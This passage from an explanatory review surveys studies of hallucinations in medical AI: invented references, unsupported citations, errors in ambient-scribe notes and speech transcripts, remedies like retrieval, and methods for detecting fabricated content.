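Neither percentage can come from 70 answers, since 91.8% of 70 is 64.3 people and 84.7% is 59.3. Some respondents presumably skipped those questions, so the number who answered each is unclear. An earlier account of the survey on Kim and colleagues' project website lists 75 participants from "medical, research, and analytical fields", most of them with an MD, a PhD or both, so some may never have treated patients. People who have been misled by a chatbot may also be more willing to fill in a survey about it.

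Even with a perfect sample, these answers could not give an error rate, because a doctor who has seen one invented fact in a thousand replies and a doctor who sees one every day would both answer "yes". The survey ran from September to December 2024, so it also describes experience with models that most people have since stopped using. It does show that professionals were encountering hallucinations in real work, including literature reviews and clinical decisions, and that they responded by checking other sources and asking colleagues.

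### What retrieval and prompting reduce

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which searches trusted documents and bases the model's answer on what it finds. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI* (Basu and Huynh, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of this and other remedies from January 2019 to April 2025. The table gives the reductions in hallucinations it reported for five approaches. Some studies tested more than one approach.

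| Approach | Studies | Reported reduction in hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Review by a human expert | 7 | 85–95% |
| Retrieval from trusted documents | 18 | 30–50% |
| Knowledge graphs (databases of medical facts and how they relate) | 12 | 25–45% |
| Having the model check its own answer | 10 | 20–35% |
| Specialised training | 10 | 15–25% |

These are relative reductions, so a 40% cut takes a hallucination rate of 60% down to 36%, and a rate of 5% down to 3%. The ranges come from studies with different tasks, models and definitions, so Basu and Huynh did not pool them. They rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Common faults were small test sets and no validation in clinical use. Seven of the 44 were themselves systematic reviews, so some evidence may be counted twice.

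Some of the figures have little evidence behind them. Basu and Huynh list a 38% reduction for "chain-of-medical-thought" prompting, which matches a single result that Kim and colleagues describe. In that study, a model wrote reports on chest X-rays and CT scans by identifying the anatomy, then the abnormalities, then the diagnosis. The 38% reduction applied only to the most serious errors, those in which the model invented or missed a disease. It is weak evidence of how well the method would work on a patient's question about a rash.

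The figure for human review is lower because experts correct most of the model's errors before they reach the patient, not because the model hallucinates less. This review takes up expert time that the software was supposed to save, and Basu and Huynh note that it is hard to scale.

Retrieval works only if the search finds the right passage and the model uses it correctly. Basu and Huynh report that retrieval works less well for rare conditions, where there is less to find, and cite a warning that an accurate passage can still reinforce a patient's misconception. In the first version of Kim and colleagues' paper, web search helped Gemini 2.0 Thinking more than DeepSeek-R1 or o3-mini. They suggest that retrieval is less effective when a model can't reconcile the retrieved information with what it has already learned.

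The clearest evidence that prompting helps is still Omar and colleagues' warning, which removed about a third of the failures on average and more than half of GPT-4o's. Liao and colleagues tested a more elaborate system that prompts a model to find the most serious error in its own answer. If the model finds one, the system retrieves a similar mistake and its correction from the Med-HEAL collection, and the model rewrites the answer. The model then compares the two versions and keeps the original if the new one is worse. This significantly improved accuracy in three of five small open models. Adding examples of past mistakes to the prompt without the self-checking did little.

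Most of this work used models that developers have since replaced, and a reduction measured on GPT-4o doesn't show how much the same remedy would help its successors. The remedy may help less if the newer model already reasons at length and searches the web, or more if that model makes better use of what it retrieves.

### Why published rates differ

The main figures describe quite different things:

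| Study | Questions | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omar and colleagues | Patient descriptions with a planted falsehood | Answers that elaborate on it | 66%, or 44% with a warning |
| Kim and colleagues | Trick questions and recall of PubMed entries | Answers with a hallucination, median model | 23.4% for general models, 48.7% for medical ones |
| Liao and colleagues | Questions about discharge summaries | Wrong answers from one small model | 36.2% |
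| Ogundoyin and colleagues | One exam scenario, asked five times | Chatbots below a cut-off for accuracy | 25–30% |
| Houston | Medical questions to five consumer chatbots | "Highly problematic" answers | About 20% |

The five entries in the table don't estimate how often a leading general model of 2026 invents something when a patient or doctor asks it an ordinary question. The exam and HealthBench results suggest that this happens much less often than the table implies, but they don't measure it.

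The test raises the rate of false answers by planting a false detail in every question. If one real question in 50 included a false detail, and a model went along with it 66% of the time, about 1.3% of all answers would be affected. That would still be many answers for a service with millions of users.

Whether a study counts claims or whole answers can matter just as much. If each claim in an answer has a 2% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one false claim. The physicians' audit by Kim and colleagues reports rates as low as 0.25% on 20 case records. These rates can't be shares of whole answers, because one bad answer in 20 would be 5%, so they aren't comparable with the 23.4% in the table.

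A model's measured hallucination rate can depend heavily on how hallucination is defined. For the same set of BioMistral-7B answers in the Med-HEAL test, the rate is 36% if every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, but about 2% if only answers with fabricated sources count.

The choice of model can matter more than all of this. In the same audit, GPT-4o's rates ranged from 18.7% to 24.6% across the three tasks, while those of o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at or below 0.5%. All three models came out in 2024 and were given the same 20 cases.

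## Invented references and citations that do not support the claim

A reference should let a reader check an answer. It fails if the source does not exist, the citation details are wrong, or the source does not support the statement. Now that many chatbots search the web or work from supplied documents, the harder problem is often a real source that supports only part of what the model wrote.

### ChatGPT's references in 2023

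In *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write 30 short papers for a general audience. The papers covered prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities in each of ten medical fields. Each had to cite at least three papers from Medline, a large database of medical journals, and give their PubMed IDs. Two researchers then searched for every reference in Medline, Google Scholar and a directory of open-access journals.

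Of the 115 references, 54 (47%) did not exist, 53 (46%) were real papers with wrong details, and 8 (7%) were entirely correct. The ID number was wrong in 93% of cases, the volume and page numbers in 64% each, and the year in 60%. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the references might have been more accurate if they had not asked for ID numbers. 66% of the references on healthcare disparities were invented, compared with 34% of those on recent advances.

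Other early tests gave similar results. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, combined six studies with 732 citations and found that 51% of the cited works did not exist. In the five medical studies, the share ranged from 17% to 69%.

### What a reference hallucination rate counts

The hallucination rate in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' results is 47% if only invented papers count, and 93% if any wrong detail counts. Researchers use both definitions. Hasnain, Aurangzeb and colleagues (2025), in *AI in conjunctivitis research*, divide the number of "fake or inaccurate" references by the total. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* counts only references with no matching publication.

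*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* (Seifi and Seyfi, 2026) tested three chatbots in March 2026 with web search turned off. It asked each for ten recent papers on each of ten topics in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries. Two specialists checked all 300 references without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

| Model | References with any error | References to papers that do not exist |
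|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 | 69% | 27% |
| Grok-4 | 73% | 50% |

Grok-4 did about as badly as GPT-5.3 on the first measure and nearly twice as badly on the second, although that difference was not statistically significant. Seifi and Seyfi ran each prompt only once, and Grok-4's results varied widely by topic, from no errors on one topic to all ten references wrong on two others.

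A model can also avoid inventing papers by citing hardly any specific ones. *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* tested models on questions about surgery for a birth defect of the penis. None of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40 citations were fabricated, but 34 were general mentions of guidelines, and the reviewers could fully verify only three.

### Recent models working from memory

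Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent count in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked models to supply it, with authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models came out between March 2023 and May 2026, and none could search the web. Software looked up each title in four indexes, and a person reviewed every near match.

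Across 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that did not exist and 14.9% were correct in every field. The five models released in 2026 did better, with 35.3% invented and 31.8% fully correct. The pooled figures depend heavily on the choice of models, because the share of invented papers ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model.

Claude Opus 4.8 has the lowest rate of invented references partly because it declined 52.1% of the requests, on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details. When it answered, it invented 21.3% of the references. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seldom declined and invented 13.0%, so its rate is higher than Opus 4.8's when refusals count in the total and lower when they don't. An editor who wants fewer fake references to reach print might prefer Opus 4.8, but someone deciding whether to trust a reference that a model has supplied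 needs the rate among answers.

The ability to find a real paper was fairly separate from the ability to describe it correctly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier about 77% of the time. Opus 4.6 got every citation field right in 54.6% of its responses, the best result of any model, while Sonnet 4.5 did so in only 19.9%. Across all the models, the most common mistake was to give the right first author and make up the rest.

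The task probably matters as much as the model. In Topaz and colleagues' test, DeepSeek-V3.1 named a real paper with a working identifier in only 45.4% of responses and got the authors right in about a fifth of those, whereas 77% of DeepSeek-V3's references in Seifi and Seyfi's test had no errors. Seifi and Seyfi let the models choose any ten papers on a topic, so a model could list the famous trials. Topaz and colleagues asked for a reference to fit a specific passage. The original reference was fabricated in 50 of their 69 passages, so an obvious real paper may not always have existed.

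Those 50 passages came from an earlier audit in which Topaz's group flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in open-access biomedical papers. One paper on bladder surgery had 30 references, 18 of them invented. The models in the new test rarely repeated the published fabrications and usually made up different ones.

### What changes when a model can search

A model that searches can copy a reference instead of recalling it, which prevents many invented references. *Trust, truth and transparency* compared nine models on surgical information. Five invented no references, including two versions of the search tool Perplexity. The worst, Grok 3, invented 34% of its references. In the hypospadias study, reviewers could verify all 47 citations from OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians.

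General chatbots are less dependable. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches*, every AI tool except OpenEvidence returned some invented citations. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version on orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7.1%) were invented. Fewer than half of the references were correct in every detail.

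A working link shows only that the page exists. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues at Stanford built SourceCheckup, a program that tests whether cited web pages support the statements attached to them. They described the first results in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) and published the full study in *Nature Communications* in 2025.

SourceCheckup generates medical questions, splits each model's response into statements and compares every statement with the sources in that response. Five models answered 1,200 questions, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The questions drew on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate articles for doctors, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. A statement passed if at least one source in the response supported it, and a response passed only if all its statements passed.

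Four of the five models cited many web addresses that did not work. GPT-4 with web search avoided that problem, but about 30% of its statements were not supported by any of its sources, and nearly half of its responses contained at least one such statement. For example, it gave a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, but the source it cited discussed only the newer biphasic type. When GPT-4 with web search answered questions based on the Reddit forum, its sources fully supported only 30% of its responses. Gemini Pro did worst, with as few as 10% of its responses across all questions fully supported.

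A version of GPT-4 made these judgements. To validate it, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and sources, and GPT-4 agreed with their consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. The models tested date from early 2024 or before, so the percentages are out of date, but researchers still distinguish between a valid link and a supported statement.

### How often people misquote sources

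Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Med-V1*, also distinguished fabricated citations from real ones that do not support the claim. They put 40 medical questions to GPT-4o and GPT-5 under seven citation formats. They counted a citation as fabricated if they could not match it to a PubMed article. If it did match, they used a small model trained for the purpose, also called Med-V1, to check whether the article's title and abstract supported the claim.

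When prompted to cite sources by PubMed ID alone, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cited only real articles, but Med-V1 classified 96.3% of GPT-4o's claims and 85.7% of GPT-5's as unsupported by those articles. In one case, GPT-5 cited a paper on imaging in keyhole surgery for a claim about skin moisturisers.

With conventional formats such as Vancouver or APA, Med-V1 found no support for 43–56% of GPT-4o's matched citations and 45–53% of GPT-5's. Jin and colleagues got a similar result when they ran Med-V1 on 57,000 statements from clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025. It found at least partial support for only 54.2% of them, so by the same rule about 46% of the guidelines' citations would count as hallucinations.

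Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies in which people checked statements in the medical literature against the sources cited. They estimate that 16.9% of the statements misrepresented the source, including 8.0% that did so seriously, and they found no improvement since the 1980s. Med-V1's much higher figure for guidelines suggests that it rejects many citations that a person with the full paper would accept, perhaps because the evidence is not in the abstract. Its figures for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are probably too high for the same reason.

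### Exact quotes from clinical guidelines

Even with a good citation, a busy clinician has to find the relevant sentence in a long document. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 14 models could quote the evidence word for word in their answers. The test used four American guidelines on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease.

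GPT-4o-mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections of the guidelines, 222 in total. One was factual, one was about a made-up patient, and one was about how to discuss a decision with a patient. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-flash, picked the relevant guideline sections for each question, and all 14 models received the same sections. They had to answer in two or three short sentences and attach a short verbatim quote to every clinical claim.

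Zhang and colleagues treated each sentence that made a clinical claim as one claim and put it through three checks:

1. **Coverage:** the claim must have a citation attached to it.
2. **Verbatim quotation:** software looks for the quote in the cited section, allowing for small differences in formatting and for words left out with an ellipsis.
3. **Support:** an LLM judge sees only the question, the claim and its quotes, and decides whether the quotes support all of the claim, part of it or none of it, or contradict it.

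Claude Opus 5 wrote 674 sentences, of which 658 made clinical claims. It attached 1,065 quotes, and all of them passed the verbatim check. The table shows the results of the remaining stages for its claims and those of GPT-5.4. The last row includes claims for which a second search of the same guideline sections found the missing evidence.

| Claims remaining | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
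| All clinical claims | 658 | 536 |
| With at least one verbatim quote | 645 (98.0%) | 527 (98.3%) |
| At least partly supported by the quotes | 643 (97.7%) | 527 (98.3%) |
| Fully supported by the quotes | 244 (37.1%) | 405 (75.6%) |
| Fully supported after a second search | 560 (85.1%) | 497 (92.7%) |

GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Some small models failed at the earlier step of quoting the source. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a verbatim quote for only 56.5% of its claims, often because it altered the wording or added a closing summary with no citation.

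### Why the quotes fell short

Claude Opus 5's quotes supported only part of the claim in 399 cases and none of it in two. In one case of partial support, the model advised discussing low-dose aspirin with a pregnant patient, at 81 mg a day from 12 weeks, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. Its quote gave the dose and the purpose but did not mention 12 weeks. The timing may well be right, but a reader can't confirm it from the quote.

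Of the 401 claims that were not fully supported, 347 had an extra detail of this kind. The other 54 are more worrying because they overstated the evidence quoted for them. In 40 of these, the model made a recommendation sound stronger than it was. In the other 14, it applied advice to too broad a group of patients or presented an association as a cause.

Most of the missing evidence was in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read. DeepSeek-V4-flash searched those sections for text to support the extra details and found some for 316 of Claude Opus 5's claims, which raised the supported share from 37.1% to 85.1%. This suggests that Claude Opus 5 mostly drew on the guidelines but quoted too little of them. The 85.1% may be too high, because only DeepSeek-V4-flash judged whether the recovered text supported the details. Software confirmed only that the text was in the guideline.

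Claim length explains only a small part of the difference between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4. The quotes fully supported 38% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims and 77% of GPT-5.4's. Longer claims need more evidence, and about half of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. If Claude Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4 and kept its own success rate at each length, the quotes would have fully supported about 45% of its quoted claims.

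The low rate of full support was also partly due to the original prompt, which asked for a "short" passage. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4. The original figure for Claude Opus 5 was also the lowest of three runs with the same prompt. The other two gave 43.4% and 43.2%.

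### The judge and the questions

The support figures depend on DeepSeek-V4-flash, which was both the main judge and one of the 14 models tested. Two of the paper's authors labelled 70 claims without seeing the model's labels, and their labels matched the model's on 91% and 89% of the claims. Both authors agreed with all 30 "fully supported" labels. Of the 30 claims labelled "partly supported", one author considered four fully supported and the other considered five fully supported. The model may therefore be slightly too strict, which would make the true figures somewhat higher.

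Other judges gave different figures, but the gap between the two models remained large. GPT-5-mini found full support for 38.9% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's. Grok-4.3 found full support for 29.6% and 64.1%, respectively.

The questions were easier than those that would come up in a clinic, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each one from a passage that contained the answer. Two clinicians reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions made with the same prompts. One approved all of them, and the other suggested changes to the wording of five. Their review shows that the questions were reasonable, but it does not show how the models would perform when the guidelines do not cover a patient's problem or the search returns the wrong section.

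Full support also doesn't make a claim correct, since a guideline can be out of date, and one of the four dates from 2019.

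## Invented and missing content in clinical notes, summaries and transcripts

When a model writes a visit note or summarises a record, a grader can check the output against the source. For a visit note, the grader compares each sentence with the transcript and decides whether anyone said it, which is easier than deciding whether a medical claim is true. Omissions are harder to find, because the grader has to pick out what mattered in the transcript and then look for it in the note.

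Many clinics now use ambient scribes, which record a consultation and draft the note. Typically, a speech recogniser transcribes the recording and a language model writes the note from the transcript. Either can introduce errors, so a note that matches its transcript can still be wrong about the visit.

### Errors per sentence

Asgari and colleagues tested the second step. They produced 18 sets of 25 notes, mostly from mock primary-care consultations and mostly with GPT-4 at temperature 0, changing the prompt or workflow between sets. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as major if, uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

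| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (17% of omissions) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

There were nine times as many omissions as hallucinations, although the omission rate was only about twice the hallucination rate. The rates differ less than the counts because the omission rate is calculated over the transcript, which is almost four times as long as the notes used for the hallucination rate. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but major omissions still outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one.

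Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations of clinically relevant facts, and the rest were mixed-up topics or guesses about causes. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan (21%), which colleagues and patients use to decide what to do next. More than half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem, and 35% background such as past illnesses, medicines and allergies.

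All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company developing such a product, and they tested only one model, which is now old. Clinicians wrote one of the 18 sets of notes for comparison. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions.

### What changing the prompt did

The pooled rate of 1.47% hides large differences between the sets. The table shows four of them, each with 25 notes.

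| How GPT-4 wrote the notes | Major hallucinations | Major omissions | Minor omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prompt | 4 | 24 | 114 |
| Structured prompt with a revised template and style rules | 1 | 10 | 74 |
| List of facts first, then the note | 25 | 47 | 188 |
| Fixed fields for an electronic record, after several revisions | 2 | 0 | 54 |

The revised prompt included instructions to record important negative findings, always state whether the patient had drug allergies, and keep any quantities mentioned. It also dropped a warning that every decision was "life or death". Because several instructions changed at once, the comparison can't show which of them helped. The fixed-field version improved even more, from 61 major omissions in the first attempt to none in the last.

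Asking the model to extract a list of facts before writing made every type of error more common. The set written this way contained 54 of the 191 hallucinations.

The smaller differences are less certain. A fall from four major hallucinations to one could easily be due to chance. The researchers also revised their prompts after seeing the errors, then tested the new prompts on the same kind of mock consultation, so the best prompts may do less well on new patients.

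### From sentences to notes

The notes averaged 29 sentences. At a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, a note of that length would contain 0.43 hallucinated sentences on average, or about three across seven notes.

If each sentence has the same probability r of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the share of n-sentence notes with at least one hallucination is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

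| Sentences in the note | Expected hallucinations | Notes with at least one | Notes with at least one major one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.22 | 20% | 9% |
| 29 | 0.43 | 35% | 17% |
| 60 | 0.88 | 59% | 32% |

In practice, errors cluster in certain notes. A model that mistakes a drug's name may repeat the mistake in the history, the medication list and the plan. The 54 hallucinations from the facts-first workflow all fell in 25 notes. Because clustering puts the same number of errors into fewer notes, the true shares of notes with errors are probably lower than those in the table.

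Other summarisation tasks have produced much higher rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for summarisation studies, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* used small models to summarise reports of procedures that remove clots from brain arteries, and found hallucination rates of 23–25%. The most common hallucination was giving the wrong side for the blocked vessel.

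### Text that the speech recogniser invents

Asgari and colleagues started from written transcripts, so their rates exclude speech recognition errors. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied such errors in Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. They used 13,140 short interview recordings of people with aphasia (a language disorder that often follows a stroke) and a comparison group.

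Researchers ran the same recordings through Whisper in April and May 2023, looked for passages that differed between the runs, and checked these by hand. One speaker mentioned only bread and peanut butter. Whisper added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl on one run and a line about egg wash on the other.

Whisper invented text in 187 recordings (1.4%). This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that Whisper repeated word for word. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the affected transcripts harmful, for example because they added violence, a false relationship or a false health condition. Whisper invented text in 1.7% of recordings of speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. Longer pauses may explain the difference, since recordings with a larger share of non-speech were more likely to contain invented text.

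By December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still produced hallucinations. But pauses and background noise remain a weakness. In 2025, Barański and colleagues found that a later version, large-v3, wrote text for 40.3% of recordings with no speech, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% for the same version on another set of non-speech recordings, and cut it to 27.3% by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026).

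Koenecke and colleagues also ran the 187 recordings through systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies. They found no comparable hallucinations and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The test was weak because they had selected recordings on which Whisper had failed. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, found that three other recognisers produced text for 25–29% of recordings that contained only noise.

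A consultation is mostly speech, so none of these rates applies to a whole visit. Invented text is most likely in quiet moments, such as when a doctor is listening to a patient's chest.

### Commercial scribes on identical consultations

The most detailed recent test, *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), covers both steps. It ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026. Two of the scribes received audio and the third received transcripts.

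Claude Opus 5 searched the 565 notes for possible errors and kept 5,898 that it considered important. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then tried to refute each one, and another model settled disagreements. The remaining 618 findings came from 177 notes (31.3%). Among notes from the mock consultations that Asgari and colleagues drew from, the share was 43.4%. The 43.4% is not directly comparable with the 35% in the table above, because it includes omissions and excludes errors that the models considered unimportant.

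Some of the errors were serious. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who relied on this note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. Two of the scribes included physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls.

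The scribes also made up patients' names and sexes when the recording left them unclear. A hospital's system would often supply these details, along with the date of the visit. The share of notes with an error falls to 24.8% if invented names, sexes and dates are not counted.

Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors, because different searches could find the same error. At that average of 0.47 errors per note, about 37% of notes would contain at least one if errors were scattered at random. The actual share was 31.3%, which suggests some clustering.

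The result depends heavily on how strict the reviewing models are. When Fox and colleagues changed only the instruction, from strict to lenient, the share of suspected errors that a model upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of a sample of notes contained an error. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples and upheld 32 of 33 confirmed findings, but they also judged all 13 rejected findings to be genuine. The strict standard may miss real errors, or clinicians may tend to agree with whatever a reviewer has flagged.

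Ontario's government had 20 approved AI scribes tested on two simulated conversations, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) reports that all 20 had at least one problem and 45% invented content. The tested versions were in use up to summer 2025, and two conversations are too few to estimate any product's error rate.

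People make mistakes in notes too. In a Veterans Health Administration study described by RT Magazine, notes from 11 AI scribes were consistently lower in quality than those 18 clinicians wrote from the same recordings. Fox and colleagues cite an AI scribe company's own comparison, in which reviewers reported hallucinations in 31% of its notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same visits.

### Scribes in real clinics

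Tests with actors leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, followed 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, who used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts it wrote for them, usually on the day of the visit.

They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real remarks that the scribe had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3%. In 5.3% of drafts, they thought an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft incorrectly recorded that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain.

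These ratings come from volunteer physicians who relied on memory, with no transcript to check. They include only the errors the physicians noticed when asked to look, so the true rates may be higher. The scribe is also two years old.

Most other evidence from clinics is less precise. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of surveyed staff reported hallucinations during a trial, and a fifth of those said they were frequent. Like the survey by Yubin Kim's group, this survey gives no error rate. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or a control group, but Fox and colleagues point out that it measured errors by survey and did not audit the notes.

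### Reports on scans and other images

Models also draft reports on X-rays, scans and endoscopies. The source is often an image, so checking a sentence means interpreting the image again. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 peer-reviewed studies published up to May 2026. Only 36 reported any clinically relevant measure, such as expert ratings, errors or time. Many of the 101 studies relied on scores for how closely the wording matched a reference report, which can stay high even when a report names the wrong lung.

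In the largest comparison they describe, readers rated AI and radiologist reports on chest X-rays:

| Readers' rating | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Missed a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Reported a finding that was not there | 11.3% | 9.7% |

The AI reports did slightly worse than the radiologists' reports on all three measures, but the readers found many errors in both. Each percentage comes from 8,580 ratings, which include repeated ratings of the same cases, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 8,580 independent ratings.

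The effect on workload varied. With AI help, radiologists read brain MRI scans in 53 seconds instead of 61. But in a study of impressions, the short conclusions of radiology reports, editing an AI draft took 18.3 seconds, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist's version, and editors changed about twice as many words. Huang and colleagues rated none of the 101 studies at low risk of bias, and they did not pool results because the studies measured different things.

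### How much clinicians can catch

Even a low error rate produces many errors when AI scribes write enough notes. One rollout covered more than 300,000 visits in ten weeks, according to *Transforming Cardiology with AI*. If 5.3% of those drafts had a potentially serious error, as at Davis, about 16,000 drafts would be affected. Clinicians who caught 90% of the affected drafts would still sign about 1,600 of them.

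The 90% is hypothetical, because none of these studies measured how many errors clinicians catch in ordinary work. Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch cardiology clinic where the scribe turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). A wrong but plausible dose or an invented normal examination finding is much easier to miss. An omission isn't visible in the note, so the clinician has to remember what the patient said, perhaps after seeing several more patients.

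At Davis, physicians left 14.9% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. They may have read some of those drafts and found nothing to correct. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. CP24 (2026) reports that Ontario didn't require users to confirm that they had checked a note, and that the province's auditor recommended making this step mandatory. A hurried doctor could still confirm a note without reading it.

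Careful checking also takes time, which AI scribes are supposed to save. Mass General Brigham reports only modest savings in documentation time, so a few extra minutes of checking per visit could cancel them out.

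## How fabricated content is detected and what the tests miss

Researchers identify false statements using clinicians, source documents and other language models. They also check whether a model changes its answer when asked the same question again, which is a warning sign. Each method misses some errors. In an experiment on HealthBench, the best-known test of open-ended medical answers, most of the errors that researchers planted did not lower the answer's score.

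### Review by clinicians

A doctor's judgement is the usual standard for checking the other methods. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang and Ko, August 2026) reviewed 71 studies from 2023 to July 2025 in which people graded a model's answers. All but one of the studies tested a version of ChatGPT.

The graders judged answers on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency. They assessed factual correctness in 45 studies. Only 12 studies considered whether an answer could cause harm, 10 whether its evidence or sources were sound, and 8 whether the model gave the same answer when asked again.

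Studies defined the same label differently. "Usefulness" meant relevance in some studies and completeness or clarity in others, and five studies didn't define their criteria. Grading panels were also small, with one or two people in 22 studies and three to five in another 25. Most panels consisted of clinicians from a single specialty.

The most common format was a five-point scale, which is poor at detecting fabrication. An accuracy score of four could mean that the answer had an invented trial, a slightly wrong dose or one vague sentence. Readers can't work out the number of false statements from such scores.

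The most common limitation reported in the studies was the graders' subjectivity. Yang and Ko recommend clearer definitions, sample answers for each score, and practice sessions before grading starts. These steps would help with disagreements over what a score means, but not with errors that the graders can't recognise. A cardiologist would probably notice a wrong statin dose, but might accept an invented registry study unless they searched for it.

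### Recognising a planted falsehood

Having a model do the checking is cheaper, and researchers can test how well it does this by giving it answers they know to be false. MedHallu, a 2025 benchmark, takes questions and correct answers from PubMedQA, a dataset based on research abstracts. For each question, a language model writes a false answer that closely resembles the correct one, and a separate process validates it. Three strong models then try to detect the false answer, and the item is rated easy, medium or hard depending on how many of them fail. The model being tested classifies answers as hallucinated or not, and its performance is measured by F1 score.

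Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, found a flaw in a widely available set of 1,000 MedHallu items. In 510 of them, the correct answer refers to its source with phrases such as "our findings", which the false answers rarely do. A model could therefore identify many correct answers by their style. The researchers dropped those items and used the other 490.

They also changed the task. A judge model graded the correct and the false answer separately, against 12 general criteria such as medical accuracy and agreement with guidelines. The researchers then calculated a paired AUROC, which measures how often the better answer gets the higher score:

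paired AUROC = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Suppose the correct answer scores higher in three of ten pairs, the two answers tie in six, and the false answer scores higher in one. Each tie counts as half a win, so the paired AUROC is (3 + 3)/10, or 0.6. A perfect judge would score 1. A judge that graded at random would score about 0.5, and so would one that gave every answer the same grade.

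| Judge | Easy items | Medium items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.757 | 0.662 | 0.397 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.772 | 0.727 | 0.500 |
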